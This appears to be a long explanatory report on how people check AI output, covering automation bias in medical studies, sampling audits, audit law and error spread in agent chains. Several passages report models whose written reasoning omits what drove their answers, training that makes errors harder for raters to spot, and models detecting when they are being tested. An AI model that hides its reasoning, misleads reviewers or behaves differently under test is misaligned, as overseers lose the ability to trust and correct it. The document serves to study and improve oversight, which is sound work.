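Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a checker more claims to check. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man, and both get the correct total of 2. One applies each rule to the patient's notes. The other confuses his age with other numbers and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test, although the notes state it directly. A doctor who saw only the totals would rate the models equally, but the second would probably fail on the next patient.

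A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, even when it is sound, because it may leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Later that year, the evaluation organisation METR argued that such results overstate the problem. When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. This suggests that written reasoning is more informative about long calculations than about simple influences, such as a suggestion in the question or an applicant's postcode.

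Results for one model may not apply to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

A loan officer who reads that a model rejected an applicant because of his debts can check the debts against his bank statements, but she can't tell from the explanation whether his postcode also counted against him. The bank can find out by changing only the postcode and running the model again.

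## Having a professional check the output

Hospitals, law firms and banks usually rely on a qualified person to find the errors that other checks miss. How well this works depends on the share of errors that person catches, the *s* in the earlier formula. Researchers can estimate this share by deliberately giving professionals incorrect AI advice. Most of these experiments come from medicine, particularly breast imaging.

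### Radiologists who see wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

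In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used written cases instead of images. ChatGPT wrote 15 cases, and two radiologists corrected them and agreed on the right answers. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of every case and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy.

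| Reviewers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced trainees in the second study did much better than the very experienced radiologists in the first, perhaps because their task was easier. The AI's errors were large, and the written findings that contradicted them were on the same page. The early-stage trainees had the same findings but still followed the AI. In cancer cases, a falsely reassuring estimate cut their rate of correct recommendations from 92% to 48%.

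Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

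Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch's experiment didn't include reading without AI, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. An eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers separates the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that these readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers on their own. They found 39% when they saw the same images with an AI system that had missed those cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

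In these cases, the AI failed to raise an alarm but suggested nothing false, which made its error easy to overlook. The same is true of a diagnosis missing from a discharge letter.

These experiments used far more errors than a working system should make, and the readings didn't affect any patients. Sánchez therefore warns against applying Dratsch's percentages to routine screening. But the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because readers who see a wrong suggestion in three cases out of ten have much more reason to become suspicious than readers who see one a month.

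### Doctors who consult a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

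Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given a set containing errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

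Training didn't make the doctors in this trial immune. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether training helped.

### When AI help raises accuracy

Doctors can also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested possible reasons, including poor prompting and doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but didn't test them. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad may leave the patient worse off by overruling the AI, as well as by following it.

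Other studies have found clear benefits. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, so the AI doesn't seem to have led readers to miss many more cancers.

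This result is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Suppose an AI system flags 90% of cancers, and readers find 95% of those, up from 80% without AI. For the other 10%, suppose their detection rate falls from 71% to 39%, as it did for the British readers. Overall detection still rises from about 79% to 89%. With these detection rates, AI helps overall as long as it flags more than 68% of cancers. But the women whose cancers it misses would have been better off without it, because readers are much less likely to find those cancers when they use AI.

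*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for automation bias in two Chinese hospitals. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot by themselves.

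A classifier could barely do better than chance at distinguishing the notes of specialists who received a report from the notes of those who did not. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct copying, which should have made the two sets of notes look different.

The classifier result is good evidence that PreA didn't change the notes in general, but weaker evidence that the specialists would have caught its errors. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and a few copied mistakes among hundreds of notes would hardly affect the classifier. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Where they had recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's more than nine times out of ten, which could mean that PreA was usually right, that the specialists followed it, or both.

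### How much people check in practice

Few studies measure how much professionals check AI output when no researcher is watching. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for referral letters and discharge papers.

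On average, these regular users said they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line. Almost two-thirds (64.3%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. If line-by-line reading catches 80% of errors and the other outputs get no check at all, they would catch only about 56% of all errors.

Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it. The correlation was moderate (−0.31) and, with 56 people, quite uncertain. Trust may lead people to check less, but people who rarely check also find fewer errors and so have little reason to lose trust. Users who had encountered an error checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the rest, either because the error made them more careful or because careful people find more errors.

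All these figures are self-reported, so people may have overstated how carefully they check. They also come from one hospital, where only 40% of the people invited were included in the analysis. The survey also can't distinguish carelessness from a sensible decision to skim simple letters.

Doctors seem to edit AI drafts of messages to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots, few clinicians used the drafts and almost all drafts needed editing. However, a doctor who edits a draft to improve its tone can still miss an error such as a wrong dose.

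Readers can also speed up with AI support. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), the mean reading time per mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Readers raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell by 7%.

Heavy use of AI may also weaken the skill professionals need to check its output. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. During colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

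### Why explanations often don't help

An explanation may help a reviewer reject advice based on bad reasoning, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Many methods construct the explanation afterwards, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The explanation may also repeat the model's error. If a model misreads a potassium result, its argument for treating the patient can follow logically from the wrong number.

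In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI model's advice helped hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement wasn't statistically significant.

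Explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education. In the reading experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI-written explanation accepted too many answers.

The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which suggests that an explanation should make checking easier. Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 support this. People solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes made mistakes. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in the hardest mazes, where checking its answers without an explanation took the most effort. For a doctor, a link to the original potassium result would probably be more useful than a paragraph about why potassium matters.

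### How training can hide errors

Developers often train language models on human judgments of which answers are better. This can make errors harder to find because raters can't penalise errors they don't notice.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the raters notice 80. If training removes exactly those 80, the model becomes much more accurate, but the same raters would miss all 20 remaining errors. A hospital that measured its reviewers' catch rate on the old model would greatly overestimate how many of the new model's errors they would find.

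Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models this way and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After the training, people were more likely to approve the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs. The trained model's programs were also harder to read.

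The models were small and the judges had little time, so a specialist checking a newer model might do better, though busy hospital doctors don't usually have ten minutes for each paragraph either.

### Which remedies have evidence

General warnings seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published his study.

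**Marking doubtful output.** The most direct evidence for any remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

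The trial can't show which of the signals helped. The traffic light also works only if at least some of the three models detect the error. The planted errors may have been easy to detect, but models often make the same mistakes, and an error that all three make would get a green light.

The choice of what to mark matters too. In another study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 30 programmers worked with AI-written code. They were faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would change. Highlighting the tokens to which the code-writing model had assigned the lowest probability didn't help them.

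A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Liu, Han and colleagues recommend this for trainee doctors. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less.

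People who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's can still defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

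The method also takes time, and a doctor who writes a whole discharge letter before reading the AI's version saves none. She could instead spend a minute listing the three or four facts that the letter must contain, which could help her notice if the AI left one out.

A second reader helps most when they don't know what the AI or the first reader concluded. In the eye-tracking study, readers with AI support overlooked 61% of the cancers that the AI missed, and readers without it overlooked 29%. If the readers' misses were otherwise independent, two readers with AI would both overlook about 37% of these cancers, while one with AI and one without would both overlook about 18%. Real readers would do worse, since some cancers are hard for everyone to see.

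Hiding the first reader's opinion matters because people can mislead each other too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But MASAI shows that two human readers aren't always better than a good AI system with fewer human readings.

**Planted test errors.** Airport security systems sometimes insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags, partly to keep screeners alert. The practice makes sense because people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The volunteers were searching images, though, and people who check AI-written text may behave differently.

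Test errors also let a hospital measure how often its staff catch mistakes. If it plants 20 wrong doses and a nurse finds 14, her catch rate is 70%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The hospital must remove every planted error before it can reach a patient. It should also plant the kinds of error its model makes, because a nurse who spots every tenfold overdose may still not notice that a drug is missing from the list.

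### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
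- disregard or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The evidence supports some of this. Competence matters, since experience protected reviewers in several experiments. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system in order to correct an error, but they have to notice the error first. The evidence for awareness is weaker, because the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

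For some systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule is closer to what the experiments support, but it doesn't apply to credit scoring or most medical AI.

Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could reasonably read "effectively" as a reason to test whether reviewers find errors, but the article doesn't require tests with planted errors. The rules may not cover the documents in Timișoara, since Stoiacovici and colleagues say that the Act doesn't govern clinicians' informal use of consumer chatbots.

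In credit scoring, a bank can put a wrong income figure into a loan file to see whether the loan officer notices, but it can't test in the same way whether she would notice a wrong risk score, because it doesn't know the right score for any single applicant.

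## Auditing the system when single outputs cannot be checked

A bank that can't check a single applicant's score can still compare a sample of past scores with repayments. Sampling also helps when checking is possible but too expensive to do every time. A hospital that sends 50,000 AI-drafted discharge letters a year can't pay specialists to compare each one with the patient's full record, but it can probably pay them to check a few hundred.

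### How a sampling audit works

1. Fix the criterion: what counts as an error, and what error rate is acceptable.
2. Draw a random sample from the outputs the system has actually produced.
3. Have experts label each one as right or wrong.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
5. Repeat the audit after every change to the system.

Auditors have to set the criterion before they see the results because people can usually find one afterwards that makes the system look good, as the COMPAS dispute showed. They also have to sample letters at random, because letters chosen by the vendor would probably understate the error rate and letters that patients complained about would overstate it.

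If a share *p* of all letters contain an error, the chance that *n* random letters contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a good result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the experts find no errors in 300 letters, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 letters without an error. If the experts find one error in 300 letters, the hospital can only say that the rate is below about 1.6%. To show that it is below 1%, the hospital would then need a sample of about 475 letters with only that one error.

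A good system can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 letters will be free of errors only 22% of the time. An auditor who wants to pass such systems more often needs a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

A bad system can also pass an audit if its owner commissions enough of them. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, each audit of 300 letters has a 5% chance of finding no errors. A company that hires ten auditors and publishes only the best result therefore has about a 40% chance of getting to claim an error rate "below 1%". The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, and the company should disclose every audit it commissions.

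The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every error. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 300 supports "below 1.2%" instead.

Checking subgroups separately requires a much larger total sample. If 5% of the hospital's patients need an interpreter, a random sample of 300 letters will include only about 15 of theirs. Finding no errors in those 15 shows with 95% confidence only that the group's error rate is below about 18%. The hospital would have to sample about 6,000 letters at random to get 300 from this group. It could instead draw 300 directly from each group, but ten groups would still require 3,000 letters. Even then, ten separate claims at 95% confidence can have a 40% chance of including at least one false one. For 95% confidence in all ten together, the hospital needs about 530 letters per group.

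When the vendor updates the model, the hospital has to sample and label new letters, because the bound applies only to the version that wrote the original sample. With monthly updates, supporting the 1% claim requires at least 3,600 labelled letters a year. The hospital could rerun the old cases and have experts label only the letters that changed, but a vendor who knows which cases the hospital reuses could tune the model to them.

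Error rates can also change while the model stays the same, because patients, borrowers and users change, so Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously. Wang estimates how long an audit result stays valid by dividing the change an auditor can tolerate by how fast the system's performance is changing. If a bank can tolerate its calibration worsening by 2 percentage points, and it worsens by half a point a month, the result stays valid for four months. Wang's examples range from months for medical AI to hours for financial trading.

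Medical device makers don't seem to plan much monitoring after release. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, cites a review that found that only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved in the United States included a prospective study of performance after release.

### Why calibration is harder to establish when errors are rare

An auditor of credit scores has to check calibration instead of counting wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of default when the true risk is 15%. The bank expects 100 defaults and gets about 150, so the error is easy to detect. Now suppose the model gives 1,000 safer applicants a 1% risk when the true risk is 1.5%. The bank expects 10 defaults and gets about 15, but 15 or more would occur about 8% of the time even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The true risk is one and a half times the stated risk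 in both cases, yet the auditor needs far more data to detect the error in the second.

Wang derives a general limit for models that state their confidence in each answer. Let ε be the share of answers that are wrong and *m* the number of labelled answers. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and *L* limits how quickly that gap can change as confidence changes. In the worst case, no method can estimate the calibration error from randomly drawn answers more precisely than roughly

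δ ≈ (*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3)

so the auditor needs about *L*ε/δ³ labels. The following figures use *L* = 1. They show only the scale, because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

| Error rate | Precision wanted | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 percentage points | 800 |
| 1% | 5 percentage points | 80 |
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 80,000 |

Wang's summary of the result, "better models are harder to audit", holds only if the auditor wants the precision to improve along with the model, which takes more labels. She usually should, since an estimate that could be off by 5 points is useless for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. If she keeps the same precision, a better model needs fewer labels, as the second row shows.

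An audit also needs a minimum number of labels to work at all. To detect a calibration error as large as the error rate ε, an auditor needs about 1/ε labels, enough to expect one wrong answer. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 labels. A sample of 300 will probably contain no wrong answers, so it can't show whether the model is overconfident.

An auditor needs far fewer labels if she can choose which answers to label. In Wang's method, the auditor first tests a range of confidence levels, then concentrates on those where she can already tell whether the model is over- or underconfident. This reduces the number of labels needed to about ε/δ², or 400 instead of 80,000 in the last row of the table. The method suits a hospital, which can decide which outputs to send to its experts, better than a bank, which has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

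These results assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly, so they don't cover a model that is well calibrated at 90% confidence but badly calibrated at 91%. The lower limit also assumes that many of the model's confidence scores are close to its actual accuracy, and it matches the best known method only up to a logarithmic factor. For systems that chain several models together, Wang calculates that the work needed to audit them can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but this is also a worst case. In a real two-step system, the estimated *L* was about twice that of a single model.

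The claim about regulation in Wang's preprint looks too pessimistic. To illustrate an audit under the EU AI Act, Wang considers ten groups, the smallest making up 5% of people, and concludes that an auditor would need 1.25 million labels, compared with about 700,000 labelled medical images in existing datasets. But the Act doesn't set the precision that Wang assumes, and the calculation seems to count the groups twice. Wang multiplies the sample size by 20 to include enough people from the smallest group, then by ten for the number of groups, although one random sample can serve them all. Without the second multiplication, the auditor would need 125,000 labels.

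### What an auditor can conclude at each level of access

An auditor who can only send queries can still run a sampling audit if she can get labels for the answers, and she can use the postcode test described earlier to look for bias. Her conclusions apply to the model that answered her, on inputs like hers. She can't tell whether customers get the same model or whether the developer trained it on her test questions. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and users usually have this level of access, while independent auditors working with the company often get partial access to the system.

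An auditor with access to the model's internals and training data can search that data for her test questions, switch off safety filters and look for signs that the model infers an applicant's ethnicity from other details. She still needs labelled answers, though. Wang proves that seeing the weights doesn't improve the basic limit on estimating calibration unless they reveal what form the calibration gap can take.

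Information inside a model may also fail to reach its output. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a clinical experiment by Basu and colleagues that found a 53-percentage-point gap between hazard detection in a model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour. An auditor who finds a drug hazard inside the model can't assume that the answer will warn the patient. The paper argues that approval for a particular use should depend mainly on independent checks, monitoring, a right of appeal and a procedure for withdrawing the system. It compares this to licensing surgeons, which doesn't require a theory of how their brains work.

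An auditor with access to the organisation can read release records and incident reports and interview staff. This can show whether the developer ran ten evaluations and published only the best one, or whether managers skipped a required safety review.

Public documents are a poor substitute for this access. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) and 24 evaluation reports. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% had no substantiation. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

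Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check* (2026), asked whether outsiders could validate 61 claims from 12 developers using only the information released with them. Outsiders could directly validate 21% of the claims. The main obstacles were vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the material needed to repeat them. A claim that can't be checked may still be true, but a hospital choosing between two models has no good way to tell.

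### Four levels of assurance about developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but the paper is quite frank about what each level would miss.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
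|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several model versions, and some internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of deeper access, samples of training logs, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
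| 3: high | Years of full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, she repeats some of the company's internal tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. At level 4, she assumes that the company may be actively trying to deceive her. According to the paper, governments might need level 4 to verify an international agreement.

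Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all general-purpose models that are within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with significant investment.

These levels concern developers' claims about safety and security, not single outputs. A level 1 auditor might report that a three-week audit found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Even a level 4 audit wouldn't show that the dose in a particular discharge letter is right. It could still help a hospital by confirming that the developer reports incidents honestly and doesn't change models without notice.

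Laws are beginning to require such audits. Illinois's SB 315 applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine their internal controls and compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must give the auditor the unredacted documents needed for the audit, although Wilson Sonsini notes that they may impose security rules. They must also publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's AB 1405, as introduced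 in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that also takes reports of misconduct. The voluntary White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

### What happened when New York required audits

Critics of AI audits worry that companies pay their own auditors, tune their systems to pass the tests and use the results as cover. New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, provides some evidence. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

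The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

Few employers have published a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. The answer depends partly on how much weight they give the tool's scores, so two companies can use the same software and only one may need an audit.

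Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and the auditors left these people out of the calculation. Including them could change the result substantially. Suppose that in the example above the tool also assessed 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2.

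Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits didn't use real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one, a random number generator produced the scores, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats applicants. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the company that published the report. Many audits also didn't give the tool's version number, so readers couldn't easily tell whether a change in results between 2023 and 2024 came from a new tool or from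 different applicants.

It is harder to tell whether payment made the auditors lenient. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have wanted to keep its clients, or employers may not have published their failures. Still, 53% of the audits included at least one unfavourable result, an impact ratio below 0.8.

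Illinois addresses the payment problem by forbidding fees that depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This removes the most obvious incentive, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues go further, wanting auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3, they also want someone other than the audited company to pay. They propose a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors.

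Tuning a system to the test is an old problem. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Language models can detect tests too. In a 2025 experiment cited in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Auditors can largely avoid this problem by sampling from logs of past outputs, because the model has already answered by the time they pick a case. They then need to know that the logs are complete, which receipts and deposited hashes help to show.

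Some companies have also used weak audits to deflect scrutiny. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. The rules are partly to blame. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting such details, including the auditor's access to the model. Readers could then see at once whether an audit had used invented applicants.

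Even a detailed report does little good if nobody competent reads it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 examination of how the city enforces that law. The city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the right department. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

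The law's defenders can fairly reply that without publication, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no reports on which to base this criticism. The researchers recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep old ones online, because some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

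## Passing an output on: how doubt about its origin spreads or disappears

A hospital can learn from an audit what share of its AI-drafted discharge letters contain errors. The family doctor who receives one of these letters usually doesn't have the audit, and she may not know that an AI drafted the letter. She copies the diagnosis into her own records, a specialist copies it from there into a referral, and an insurer's AI system summarises both. The diagnosis now appears in four documents, and any doubt about it may have disappeared.

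### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose four AI systems work one after another, each makes an error in 5% of cases, and nobody checks their work. The chance that all four get it right is 0.95^4, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of at least one error. With ten systems, that chance rises to 40%.

This calculation treats errors as independent and assumes that later steps neither correct an early error nor make it harder to find. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether errors become harder to find, using four AI agents that produced financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. After the first step, the researchers changed 346 figures, mostly by 15–40%. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the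 false figures at that point but only 50.9% in the final report.

In one of their examples, a company's costs appear as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain problems. A reader of the final report sees a growth rate with a plausible reason for it.

Singh and Pawar also compared early and late checks, using software that matched figures against reference values. With no check, 60.7% of the false figures survived. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks after every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to late checks, because no agent was left to correct what the final check found. In a separate test, similar software detected 67.1% of the false figures in the final report, and a person could have acted on those. But the check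 after the first step alone caught 75.4%, and correcting a figure at that stage is much easier than repairing a report based on it.

An error does more damage when every step depends on it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into six arrangements of cooperating agents, including votes and debates. Accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the error in their shared input. It fell by about 2–4 points when only one agent received the error, presumably because the others could outvote or correct it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that most failures a chain couldn't recover from began with a bad plan in the first step.

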